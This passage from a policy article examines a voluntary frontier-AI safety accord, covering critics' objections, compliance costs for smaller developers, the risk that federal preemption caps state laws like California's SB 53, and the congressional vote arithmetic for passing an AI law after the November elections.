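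Critics' main objection is that the companies set their own tests. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made this point about Hassabis's plan in July, and it applies equally to the accord. He argued that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries and banks faced real consequences for ignoring them, whereas voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also feared that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act. This second danger is perhaps more serious, because a weak agreement can delay a stronger law.

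Smaller companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but asked who writes them and whose interests they protect. He also worried about the cost of compliance, which would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. For example, if an internal team, an auditor and extra testing cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%.

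Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. Thomas thinks that even at the frontier, taking part would cost little compared with computing power. Both replies depend on where the boundary is set. Thomas concedes that established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves, and he would give that decision to the government supervisor. Gomez may still be right about who should set the boundary, although Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's assessment, has its own interest in light requirements.

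Companies outside the accord have at least one other forum for setting standards. In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including Cohere, Mistral, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call" that commits them to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore help write two sets of standards, and could favour the less demanding one.

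### How a federal law could become a ceiling

The accord says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Whether such a law would help depends largely on how it affected state laws.

Congress can override state law in two ways. It can set a federal minimum, or floor, and let states require more. Or it can take over the whole subject and forbid states to regulate it, in which case the federal minimum is also the most that any state can require, though companies could still choose to do more.

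If Congress enacted the four layers as they stand and barred states from regulating frontier AI safety, every large developer would need an auditor, which is more than California requires. But Illinois could no longer make companies publish a summary of the audit, and California could no longer punish a company for violating its published framework. The public might learn less about the companies than it does now. States also could not tighten their laws in response to a new incident, so the override would remove one of the few ways American requirements have become stricter.

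The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law sets out the override of state law in far more detail than the tests, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress followed the proposal closely, state rules could disappear the day the law took effect, years before the federal tests meant to replace them were ready.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes any federal override of state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. Even then, states would lose only the specific functions that Congress had taken over, and companies that complied would get no immunity from lawsuits. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes that the government hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum federal standards. This would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which has no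 such minimum. Congress could adopt both ideas and still leave states free to go further.

The administration has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department was due to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer them to a Justice Department task force. The Federal Communications Commission was then to consider a national reporting and transparency standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could replace the states' disclosure rules without requiring any company to be safer. The states would probably argue in court that the commission has no authority to issue it.

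### Congress after the November elections

The elections made a broad override harder to pass. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that argues for stronger AI rules, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January, a bill to override state laws will need Democratic support in both chambers. Democrats could demand strict federal requirements in return, which would bring the result closer to Anthropic's proposal.

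A strict law would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin thinks this is achievable, because several Republican senators have pushed for action on AI. But Trump could veto the bill. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin doubts they could get that many without weakening the bill until it achieved little.

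He expects more from narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and making companies secure their model weights. Congress could also attach AI provisions to a bill that a president would find very hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of an override can use the same route, and the public can easily miss a few sentences in a very long bill.

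Congress was considering many AI measures in August, according to ARI, but does not appear to have passed an override by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
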